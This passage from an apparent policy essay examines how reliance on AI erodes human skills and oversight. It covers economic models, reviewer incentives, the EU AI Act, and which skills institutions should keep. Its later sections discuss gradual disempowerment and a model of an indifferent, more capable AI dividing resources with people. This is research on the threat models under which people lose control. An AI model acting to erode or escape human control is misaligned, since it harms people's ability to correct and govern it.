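Engagement may not produce even the smaller rise. In one illustration, Singh and colleagues set *φ* to 0.5 and *γ* to 0.3. At those rates, engaging this worker in a fifth of the work leaves her skill only 0.019 higher than not engaging her, and a failure would have to matter about 29 times as much as ordinary output for engagement to be worthwhile. However, the same illustration sets *δ* to 0.05, which reduces the output lost to engagement by a factor of twenty, and a failure then has to matter only 1.4 times as much. An agency deciding whether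 practice is worthwhile should therefore start by measuring how much output it loses to practice.

The agency also has to decide whose losses to count. A wrongly refused claimant may lose her home, but the agency pays only for an appeal, if she makes one. Keeping staff in practice could easily be worth the money to the public without saving the agency enough to cover it.

### When workers can choose their employer

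Singh and colleagues then add a second, identical firm that pays the same wages, as firms with standard salary bands roughly do. Workers choose between the two partly by how much skill each job would build, so a firm can use engagement to attract them.

This can reverse the earlier pattern, so that among workers less skilled than the AI, firms engage the more skilled ones most. Involving them reduces output less because they are nearly as good as the AI, and extra skill adds more to their future wages. A more capable AI now increases engagement because workers have more to learn from it. Greater reliability can increase or decrease engagement. It gives workers fewer chances to practise, which makes engagement less attractive to them, but it also makes each worker more profitable to recruit if the AI was previously failing often.

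Mobility doesn't always help. If workers care little about what a job teaches them, firms engage them less than a single employer would, as Becker's argument implies. Two identical firms can also end up behaving differently. In one example, a firm that fully engages its workers earns 7.465 per worker, while a rival that doesn't engage them at all earns 7.732, because workers later move to it and bring their skill. The example assumes an AI that fails 72% of the time at first and 48% later, so it shows that free-riding is possible but not that it is likely.

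The model also assumes that employers can see how skilled a worker is. If AI makes everyone's work look equally good, employers may not be able to tell, and a worker would gain less from choosing the job that teaches her more.

### The augmentation trap

*The Augmentation Trap* (Caosun and Aral, 2026) models how much AI a worker would use if she knew exactly how it would affect her skill. In the model, a worker who uses AI for half her work eventually falls to half her potential skill. She may still choose to use it because the gains come before the losses.

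Their equations can show this for a tool that helps novices and experts equally. The table applies the values from one of their illustrations to a moderately useful tool, with output without AI set at 100. The worker thinks about ten years ahead, and the manager about three.

| | Worker chooses | Manager chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Share of AI use | 12.5% | 26% |
| Output at first | 111 | 119 |
| Output in the long run | 98 | 93 |
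| Years until output falls below 100 | 7 | 4.5 |
| Skill in the long run, as a share of potential | 88% | 74% |
| Total value to the worker, compared with no AI | +1.6% | −0.3% |

When the worker chooses, she ends up less productive than before but is better off overall, because the early gains outweigh the later losses. Caosun and Aral call this "steady-state loss". They use "augmentation trap" for cases like the one in the second column, where someone else chooses and the worker would have been better off without AI. Her loss in that column is tiny, but it would be larger if she also valued her skill for other reasons, such as being able to change jobs. The manager will probably have left before output falls below its original level.

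They also find that a tool which largely replaces expertise can widen the skill gap within a team. Juniors gain most from the tool, rely on it most and eventually lose all their skill, while seniors hardly use it and keep improving. Under a somewhat more impatient manager, a worker who would have kept improving can end up relying on the tool and losing their skill.

These results assume that using AI never builds skill and that the tool never improves. The first assumption doesn't fit the customer-support agents who became faster with an AI assistant and stayed faster when it failed. A tool that kept improving could make up for the lost skill, at least while it worked.

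Skill can decline even without an impatient manager. In *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (2026), people hand over more work whenever the AI has recently done better than they have. This improves their results at first, but some end up relying on the AI and doing worse than if they had never had it.

A manager may see no sign of this in the accounts. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) extends the trap to whole organisations and finds that the wage savings always appear in the accounts, but the lost ability to adapt never does. In a hospital study, *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (2026), clinicians who planned cancer treatment with AI worried about losing their skills. An administrator replied, "Good luck selling that when we're 15% faster."

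### Paying people to stay alert

An employer that wants careful reviewers could try paying for accuracy, but Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon found that this becomes very expensive as AI improves. In *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove more generally that if pay rises linearly with accuracy, it must grow at least in proportion to 1/*p*, where *p* is the AI's error rate.

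Suppose the agency's advisor is wrong in 2% of its 10,000 cases, and that checking a case properly catches any error but takes effort that a reviewer values at £1. If she approves everything, she is right 98% of the time. Checking raises her chance of being right by only 2 percentage points, so a correct decision has to earn her £50 before the effort is worthwhile. The agency would pay £500,000 a year for £10,000 worth of effort. If the advisor's error rate fell to 0.5%, the agency would pay £2 million.

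Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* lists three ways a rational employer might respond. The employer could delay adopting the AI, accept occasional failures without human review, or choose a less reliable AI that keeps people alert. It could also look for an AI whose weak points are predictable, so that people know where to check.

The result assumes that the employer can't observe effort and rewards only correct answers. It also assumes that reviewers care only about money and effort, whereas many caseworkers would check a file because a claimant's rent depends on it. Yin and colleagues' model also doesn't allow fines. If the agency could fine the reviewer £50 for every error she let through, she would have the same reason to check, and the agency would pay almost nothing. Few employers fine their staff, but a professional who might lose her licence faces a similar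 threat.

Yin and colleagues propose a cheaper solution, planting errors and paying a bonus for each one caught. If 5% of cases contain a planted error and the bonus is £20, checking a case is worth £1 on average, however good the advisor is. The bonuses come to £10,000 a year, and the agency would also have to pay someone to write convincing errors.

### Who gains from keeping people skilled?

AI vendors have the weakest reason to preserve their customers' skills. According to *Brainrot* (2026), developers have tuned current assistants to complete tasks eagerly while asking little of the user. Caosun and Aral write that designs that preserve skill and designs that erode it both raise output at first, so whichever raises it more tends to do better in sales demonstrations and with purchasing departments.

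Lost skill may even help vendors keep customers. *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption* (2026) models it as a switching cost of giving up AI, which grows the longer people have used it. This would discourage customers from giving up AI, but not from moving to another vendor with a similar product. But vendors also have some interest in skilled users, since the customer-support assistant learned from the best agents' chats.

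Employers seem willing to train people to use AI, which is different from maintaining their ability to work without it. In the experiment reported in *Beliefs about Bots* (2025), telling employers how far AI could automate their work raised the share planning further staff training by about 5 percentage points, from 76%. This information had no meaningful effect on plans for general training such as part-time study.

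Workers have more to lose, because a decline in skill affects the rest of their careers. Their influence depends on whether they can leave. Caosun and Aral contrast a software engineer in a city with many employers, who will resist a workflow that erodes her skill, with one in a company town, who has less reason to resist. Some people practise anyway, such as a cancer doctor in the hospital study who chose to make at least one treatment plan a week without AI. But if promotion depends on this quarter's output, workers may use AI as heavily as an impatient manager would want.

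A profession can deal with free-riding better than a single firm can. If every accounting firm has to train juniors or pay into a common training fund, none gains by leaving the training to competitors. But the profession's senior members would have to vote for this, and they may retire before the shortage of experts arrives.

The state has a reason to pay when failures harm people outside the organisation. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) notes that governments already subsidise training in aviation, medicine and defence, and recommends public funding for "flight simulators for work" in areas such as cybersecurity and emergency response.

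Publicly funded training doesn't always build skill. *Did US Worker Retraining Reduce Participant Automation Exposure?* (2026) found that the main American retraining programme had largely failed to make workers more resilient to automation, although few of the people studied had received formal retraining. Employer-led programmes, especially apprenticeships, were most strongly associated with success. This gives governments a modest reason to subsidise training posts inside organisations, where people can practise on real cases.

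### Contracts, liability and licences

A government department can use its purchasing contracts to help protect its officials' skills. It could require an AI advisor that lets officials record their own view before seeing its recommendation, shows how often they open the original documents, and can be used with its recommendations turned off during tests. But such a contract binds only the vendor, so the department's own managers still have to give staff time to practise. The department has more power if it hires a firm to decide claims on its behalf, because it can ask how the firm's staff perform on unaided tests.

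A buyer who can't test a supplier's staff might look at how much the supplier promises to pay for mistakes. Bauer, who runs a compliance advisory firm, argues that such a promise can reveal skill that no longer shows in the work. A firm whose people can catch the AI's errors expects to pay out less often, so it can afford to promise more than a firm whose people can't.

The law limits how well this works. Suppose a mistake would cost the client £100,000, but they could prove fault only half the time. The promised payment would have to be £200,000 to cover the expected loss. English courts may refuse to enforce a sum out of all proportion to the client's legitimate interest, and Bauer assumes that American courts would allow only the loss itself. The client also learns nothing from a promise if somebody else pays, as in German child protection, where the state takes over the liability.

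Insurance can weaken the signal in the same way, but an insurer could restore it by charging less to firms whose staff pass unaided tests. The insurer would need evidence that good test results lead to fewer claims, which would be hard to gather when failures are rare.

De Chiara, Manna and Singh find in *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* that making AI operators legally liable can be desirable only if it leads them to monitor the system. An agency that treats compensation as a normal running cost would pay its claimants and let its reviewers' skills fade.

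Licensing is more direct. All US airlines must give their pilots simulator practice in flying by hand, so none can save money by skipping it. Medical or accounting regulators could similarly require people to pass a test without AI to renew their licences. Competitors would then share the cost, and employers could see who had kept their skills. The requirement wouldn't cover most caseworkers and policy officials, who don't need a licence, and a poorly chosen test would make people practise the wrong things.

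### What the EU AI Act asks of overseers

The EU's AI Act divides responsibility for human oversight between the provider that develops a high-risk system and the deployer that uses it. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them (the current text is on the European Commission's *Article 14* page). Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support (reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 26 Obligations of Deployers of High-Risk AI Systems*).

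Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires deployers of high-risk AI systems to assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence". This could be a reason to keep people skilled, since someone who can't judge a case may not be competent to oversee the AI that decides it. But the article doesn't specify how to measure competence or how often overseers should practise without the AI, and it leaves deployers free to organise their own resources. A regulator that wanted regular unaided tests would therefore have to argue that "necessary competence" implies them.

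The Act also requires providers to help overseers stay aware of automation bias. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that this puts too much of the responsibility on providers, because the bias also depends on the setting in which people use the system. A provider can put a warning on the screen, but it doesn't control how many files an official has to approve in an afternoon. The paper also argues that the duty will be hard to enforce.

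An amending law, described in Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, also postponed these requirements for high-risk systems when it took effect on 27 July 2026. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 to those built into other products, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*.

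## Which skills should people keep if AI does the work better?

Contracts, licences and subsidies can make organisations pay for practice, but someone still has to decide which skills are worth practising, and many aren't. When an AI does a task better than people, there are four possible reasons to keep the human skill: people may have to take over from the AI, check its advice, answer for its decisions, or take control back from it. The first two matter less as the AI becomes more reliable, but the other two can apply however good it gets.

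### The case for letting go

Few engineers can still use a slide rule, and few offices employ anyone who writes shorthand. Hardly anyone wants either skill back, because people learned them to get something done and a machine now does it faster.

Practice also takes time that people could spend learning something else. In the earlier example, deciding a tenth of an agency's claims without AI took 2,000 extra hours a year. That is 50 hours for each of forty reviewers, enough for a good course in interviewing distressed claimants.

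This argument now covers much more than clerical work. As of late 2026, AI systems have solved famous open problems in mathematics and can write software from start to finish. They have also found critical flaws in the internet's core infrastructure, as Ball (2026) describes in *The Silent Consensus*. AI is now better than officials at much analytical work.

### When adding a person makes things worse

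When people and AI work together, the weaker partner can lower the quality of the result. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that compared people alone, AI alone and people working with AI. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the person or the AI alone by 0.23 standard deviations. In nearly all the experiments, the person saw the AI's output and then made the final decision.

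When people outperformed the AI, combining the two beat either alone. When the AI was better, adding a person lowered performance by 0.54 standard deviations compared with the AI alone. Two tasks from a study by Cabrera and colleagues, with the same design and an equally accurate AI, show the difference.

| Correct answers | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
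| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust themselves over the AI.

This was an early finding, mostly about older kinds of AI. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the studies from 2022 and 2023, taken by themselves, showed no overall effect. But newer evidence agrees with the original result. For *AutoAnalysis* (2026), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone had AI agents find and analyse 420 papers on generative AI. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations, but worse than whichever was better of people alone and AI alone, by 0.35. The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because most experiments never tested the AI alone. The researchers also checked only small samples of the agents' work. Results were better where people and AI handled different parts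 of a task, though other differences between the experiments could explain this.

The experiments may also have given people little chance to do well. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 studies behind the 2024 analysis and found that only ten had told any participants whether their answers were right. When people saw the AI's explanations without this feedback, people and AI together performed 0.31 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. When people received both explanations and feedback, the combination performed 0.30 standard deviations better, though the estimate was too uncertain to rule out no benefit. None of the studies varied feedback experimentally, so other differences between them may explain the results.

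A calculation shows why a very good AI is hard to improve on. The earlier formula for the benefits agency assumed that reviewers never overturn a correct recommendation. If they overturn a share *f* of the correct ones, they reduce the total number of errors only when

*f < (1 − a)c ÷ a*

where *a* is the share of cases the advisor gets right and *c* is the share of its errors that reviewers correct. The table assumes 10,000 cases and reviewers who correct 80% of the errors.

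| Wrong decisions | No reviewers | Overturn no correct advice | Overturn 1% of it | Overturn 2% of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advisor right in 98% of cases | 200 | 40 | 138 | 236 |
| Advisor right in 99.5% of cases | 50 | 10 | 110 | 209 |

If reviewers wrongly reject one good recommendation in a hundred, they improve decisions when the advisor is right 98% of the time but make them worse when it is right 99.5% of the time. On these figures, an agency with the better advisor should stop reviewing its recommendations unless the reviewers are exceptionally careful. But the figures reflect only the accuracy of today's decisions, and Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates don't cover skill retention or how organisations perform in the long run.

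### How large a reserve?

As the AI fails less often, the public and the firm that pays for people to practice their skills both have less need for a human fallback.

It also justifies keeping fewer skilled people than one might expect. The agency's 10,000 claims a year come to about 190 a week. If each takes three hours without AI, a week-long outage would require about 17 people working full-time. If only one claim in ten is too urgent to wait, two people could handle the urgent ones.

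A second AI from another supplier might be a cheaper reserve than people. It would help during an outage, but less with unfamiliar cases, because different models can make similar errors. People aren't always better with these either. After a flood, an AI given the rules of a new relief scheme may apply them better than officials who first read them that morning. Institutions therefore need a human reserve most where failure is sudden and nobody can wait, as in a cockpit, and least for work that an office can postpone.

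### When is checking easier than doing?

Some answers are much easier to check than to produce. Anyone can confirm that a school timetable has no clashes, though drawing it up may take days. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (Wood and Rebera, 2026) describes a hypothetical security system that flags an unarmed person as a threat for reasons nobody can reconstruct. Someone watching the video can see that the person has no weapon, without knowing how the system works.

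Checking is easy in these examples because the standard is clear and the checker can see all the relevant facts. The flood memo was harder to check because its arithmetic was right but it left out a village. To notice the omission, the official had to think about where the water would go, which is much of the work of writing the memo. When the likely mistake is an omission, a checker needs most of the skill needed to do the job.

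Checking is also hard when no later event shows who was right. In his Social Europe essay, Šucha considers AI safe for screening sources and for forecasts that people compare with reality every day, but unsafe for drafting a minister's options, where the wording affects what seems politically possible and there are no later facts to check it against.

Someone can still learn when an advisor tends to be right or wrong without being able to do its work. In the three studies for which Berger and colleagues had case-by-case data, when an AI performed better than participants did, they learned to follow it only if they had useful signals about it. A caseworker might similarly learn that the advisor often mishandles foreign pensions. This knowledge takes less effort to maintain than the full skill, but the next version of the advisor may make different mistakes.

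A better AI advisor can also make people worse at checking its advice. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites an experiment in which recruiters with a higher-quality AI read résumés less carefully and performed worse than recruiters with a deliberately imperfect one.

### Decisions that someone has to answer for

A government has to give reasons for its decisions, and an official has to take responsibility for them. An AI may write the reasons more clearly than she would, but if she can only repeat its draft, she can't tell a claimant whether a different fact would have changed the outcome.

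Keeping a person in the process doesn't guarantee that anyone can do this. Wood and Rebera point out that the person may not understand the system well, have time to intervene, or resist automation bias enough to question its output. They also argue that people notice morally important details that nobody can turn into rules, since otherwise engineers would probably have programmed them in already. This argument is weak for modern AI, which learns many patterns from examples rather than from stated rules. Their point about responsibility is more convincing. The public can question an official, discipline her or vote out her minister, but none of these works on a program.

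A person doesn't have to be better than the AI to answer for a decision. A minister can answer for a new bridge without being able to calculate its loads, as long as she understands the engineers' assumptions and can refuse to approve the bridge. The skills to keep are therefore understanding the AI's reasons, questioning them and saying no. Much office work needs none of these skills, because nobody will ever ask for a justification.

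### Could people take control back?

People who no longer know how to run an institution would struggle to take it back from an AI. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar six-step argument about whole societies. The argument does not require an AI that plots to seize power.

1. People depend on large systems such as the economy, culture and the state. These serve human interests fairly well today, but not automatically.
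2. People influence these systems deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy. They also influence them simply because the systems need human labour and thought.
3. If AI supplies the labour and thought, both kinds of influence weaken, and the systems may drift away from what people want.
4. Where a system already rewards harmful behaviour, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
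5. Trouble in one system spreads to others. A company that grows rich by replacing workers, for example, can use the money to change laws and public opinion.
6. If the drift goes far enough, people can no longer command resources or influence outcomes, and may even struggle to survive.

Kulveit and colleagues compare a state that lives on taxes from AI with one that lives on oil. A government that doesn't need its citizens' taxes has less reason to listen to them. Officials and soldiers can also restrain a government by refusing orders, but this restraint weakens if AI does their jobs. Elections might continue while politicians increasingly ask AI which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing law is. A country could choose to keep people involved, but it might then fall behind countries that don't.

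Advice alone can create dependence, as Oberman (2026) shows in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* with a model of an AI that can only talk. The share of a person's behaviour that follows the advice changes after each exchange:

*new share = (1 − δ) × old share + η × (1 − old share)*

Here *η* is how strongly the advice builds reliance and *δ* is how quickly reliance fades. With invented values of 0.1 and 0.05, a person who starts by deciding everything alone ends up following the advice about two-thirds of the time, even though she can always ignore it. The model leaves out people who use advice to form their own plans, as a good advisor would encourage. It also leaves out any decline in unaided skill, which would make people worse off when they did decide alone.

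*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that people would keep more power than Kulveit and colleagues expect. On this view, people would still own capital, so they would receive income even if nobody earned wages. Power might become concentrated in a few owners and officials, but they could ask truthful AI systems for warnings and would have strong reasons to act on them. The paper considers the serious dangers to be AI with the wrong goals and extreme concentration of power. It also argues that a gradual problem would leave time to respond, and that if an AI's goals were reliably good for people, handing decisions to it could be an improvement, because people can be selfish and incompetent.

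Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticizes the scenario for including only feedback that makes matters worse. The scenario leaves out protest, political conflict and changes in public attitudes, which have redirected earlier technologies. Many people who lose their jobs or their say in government will presumably object.

These criticisms make complete disempowerment seem less likely, but people still have reason to keep their skills. Ownership is only as secure as the courts and officials who enforce it, and formal authority can become empty. British ministers, for example, govern in the King's name, but the King doesn't make the decisions. People can also respond in time only if they are still able to act once they notice the problem. If protesters force a government to switch off an AI that runs its tax office, the government will need people who can collect the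 taxes.

Human skill may not give people bargaining power forever. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) models people and a much more capable AI as two parties dividing resources. If AI makes resources four times as productive, people need only a quarter of them to be as well off as before. An AI with no concern for people would gain from giving them that quarter only if it could produce less than 75% of its full output without them. Once it can produce more than that alone, people can keep their old standard of living only if they can impose large costs on the AI or if it cares about their welfare. Keeping skills can therefore help people correct their institutions while AI still depends on people, but AI must still be built with the right goals.

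### The dispute of November 2026

In November 2026, leaders of AI companies argued in public about how much people should hand over to AI. Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, give authority to superintelligent AI. Supporters of this view argue, for example, that once self-driving cars are safer than human drivers, people should drive far less, if at all.

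Mills quoted a February interview in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said "we really want to turn it over" to AI when decisions put lives or safety at stake. Amodei had also said there would be "many cases where we do want to stay in charge", even if people made worse decisions. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said, "I want people to have the agency over the future."

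Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted to "surrender human free will". He wrote that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes" and that society should never sacrifice "legitimacy or self-determination" for efficiency or security (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). Axios stood by its story. Amodei called handing governance to AI "a terrible idea" but had a mixed view of letting it complete tasks such as designing a cancer drug (Constantin, 2026, *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*). Earlier that month, Altman had used the same phrase about a gradual handover.

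Amodei also accused rivals of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products" (quoted in Mills, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, 2026). All these companies sell systems that do more and more work by themselves, so their leaders' statements are weak evidence of what the companies will do.

People who think a handover to AI is inevitable have little reason to maintain the skills that would help them avoid it. Many of them don't welcome the handover they expect. Ball, who works on long-term strategy at OpenAI, called this expectation a "silent consensus" and said in a lecture that it is consensus "because people share the intuition that it is inevitable" (The Harvard Crimson, *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans*, 2026). *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) quotes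 someone at a large AI company who expects AI to rule people permanently but says, "It's not my preferred outcome".

Amodei's distinction between governing and completing a task is useful, but an AI advisor in a government office can do both. An advisor that assesses one benefit claim is completing a task, but if it assesses every claim in the country and officials approve whatever it recommends, it is close to governing. This can happen without any minister choosing to hand over power.

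### Three tasks in one agency

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) focuses on what people want to keep doing rather than on what AI can do. Šucha argues that each institution should decide in advance which work to keep for people, and should then defend that boundary, because otherwise it will disappear one case at a time. The four reasons lead to different answers for three of the benefits agency's tasks.

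| Reason to keep the skill | Formatting a table | Assessing a benefit claim | Deciding whether to replace the AI supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking over | Weak, since an untidy table will do | Moderate, for urgent claims | Strong, since the supplier may be what failed |
| Checking the AI | Weak, since comparing figures is easy | Strong, since a missing fact is hard to see | Strong, since the advisor would be judging its own replacement |
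| Answering for the decision | None | Strong | Strong |
| Taking control back | None | Moderate, since staff could run the service again | Strongest, since this decision is how the agency regains control |

The agency's staff don't need to keep their table-formatting skills. An AI might drop a row or change a figure, but a simple program can catch those errors by comparing the new table with the original.

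Assessing a claim takes several skills, and the agency doesn't need to keep them all. Software can calculate the entitlement. Every official who signs a refusal should be able to establish the claimant's circumstances, notice what the file leaves out and explain the result. A smaller group should also practise deciding difficult claims from scratch, so that the agency has a reserve and someone to train newcomers. If the advisor becomes accurate enough, the law could let it approve simple claims on its own, because a claimant who receives the full amount seldom needs an explanation. The agency would still have to audit these approvals for overpayments.

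Deciding whether to replace the supplier is the hardest skill to maintain, because the decision may come up only once in five years. The agency could practise by running a rival advisor on 1,000 old claims every year. If both advisors are right 98% of the time, each makes 20 mistakes, so they can disagree on at most 40 claims. If each claim takes three hours, four experienced people could settle these in a week. They would also need to check some of the claims on which the advisors agree, since both may make the same mistake. If those four people leave and aren't replaced, the agency won't be able to tell which advisor is right when they disagree.
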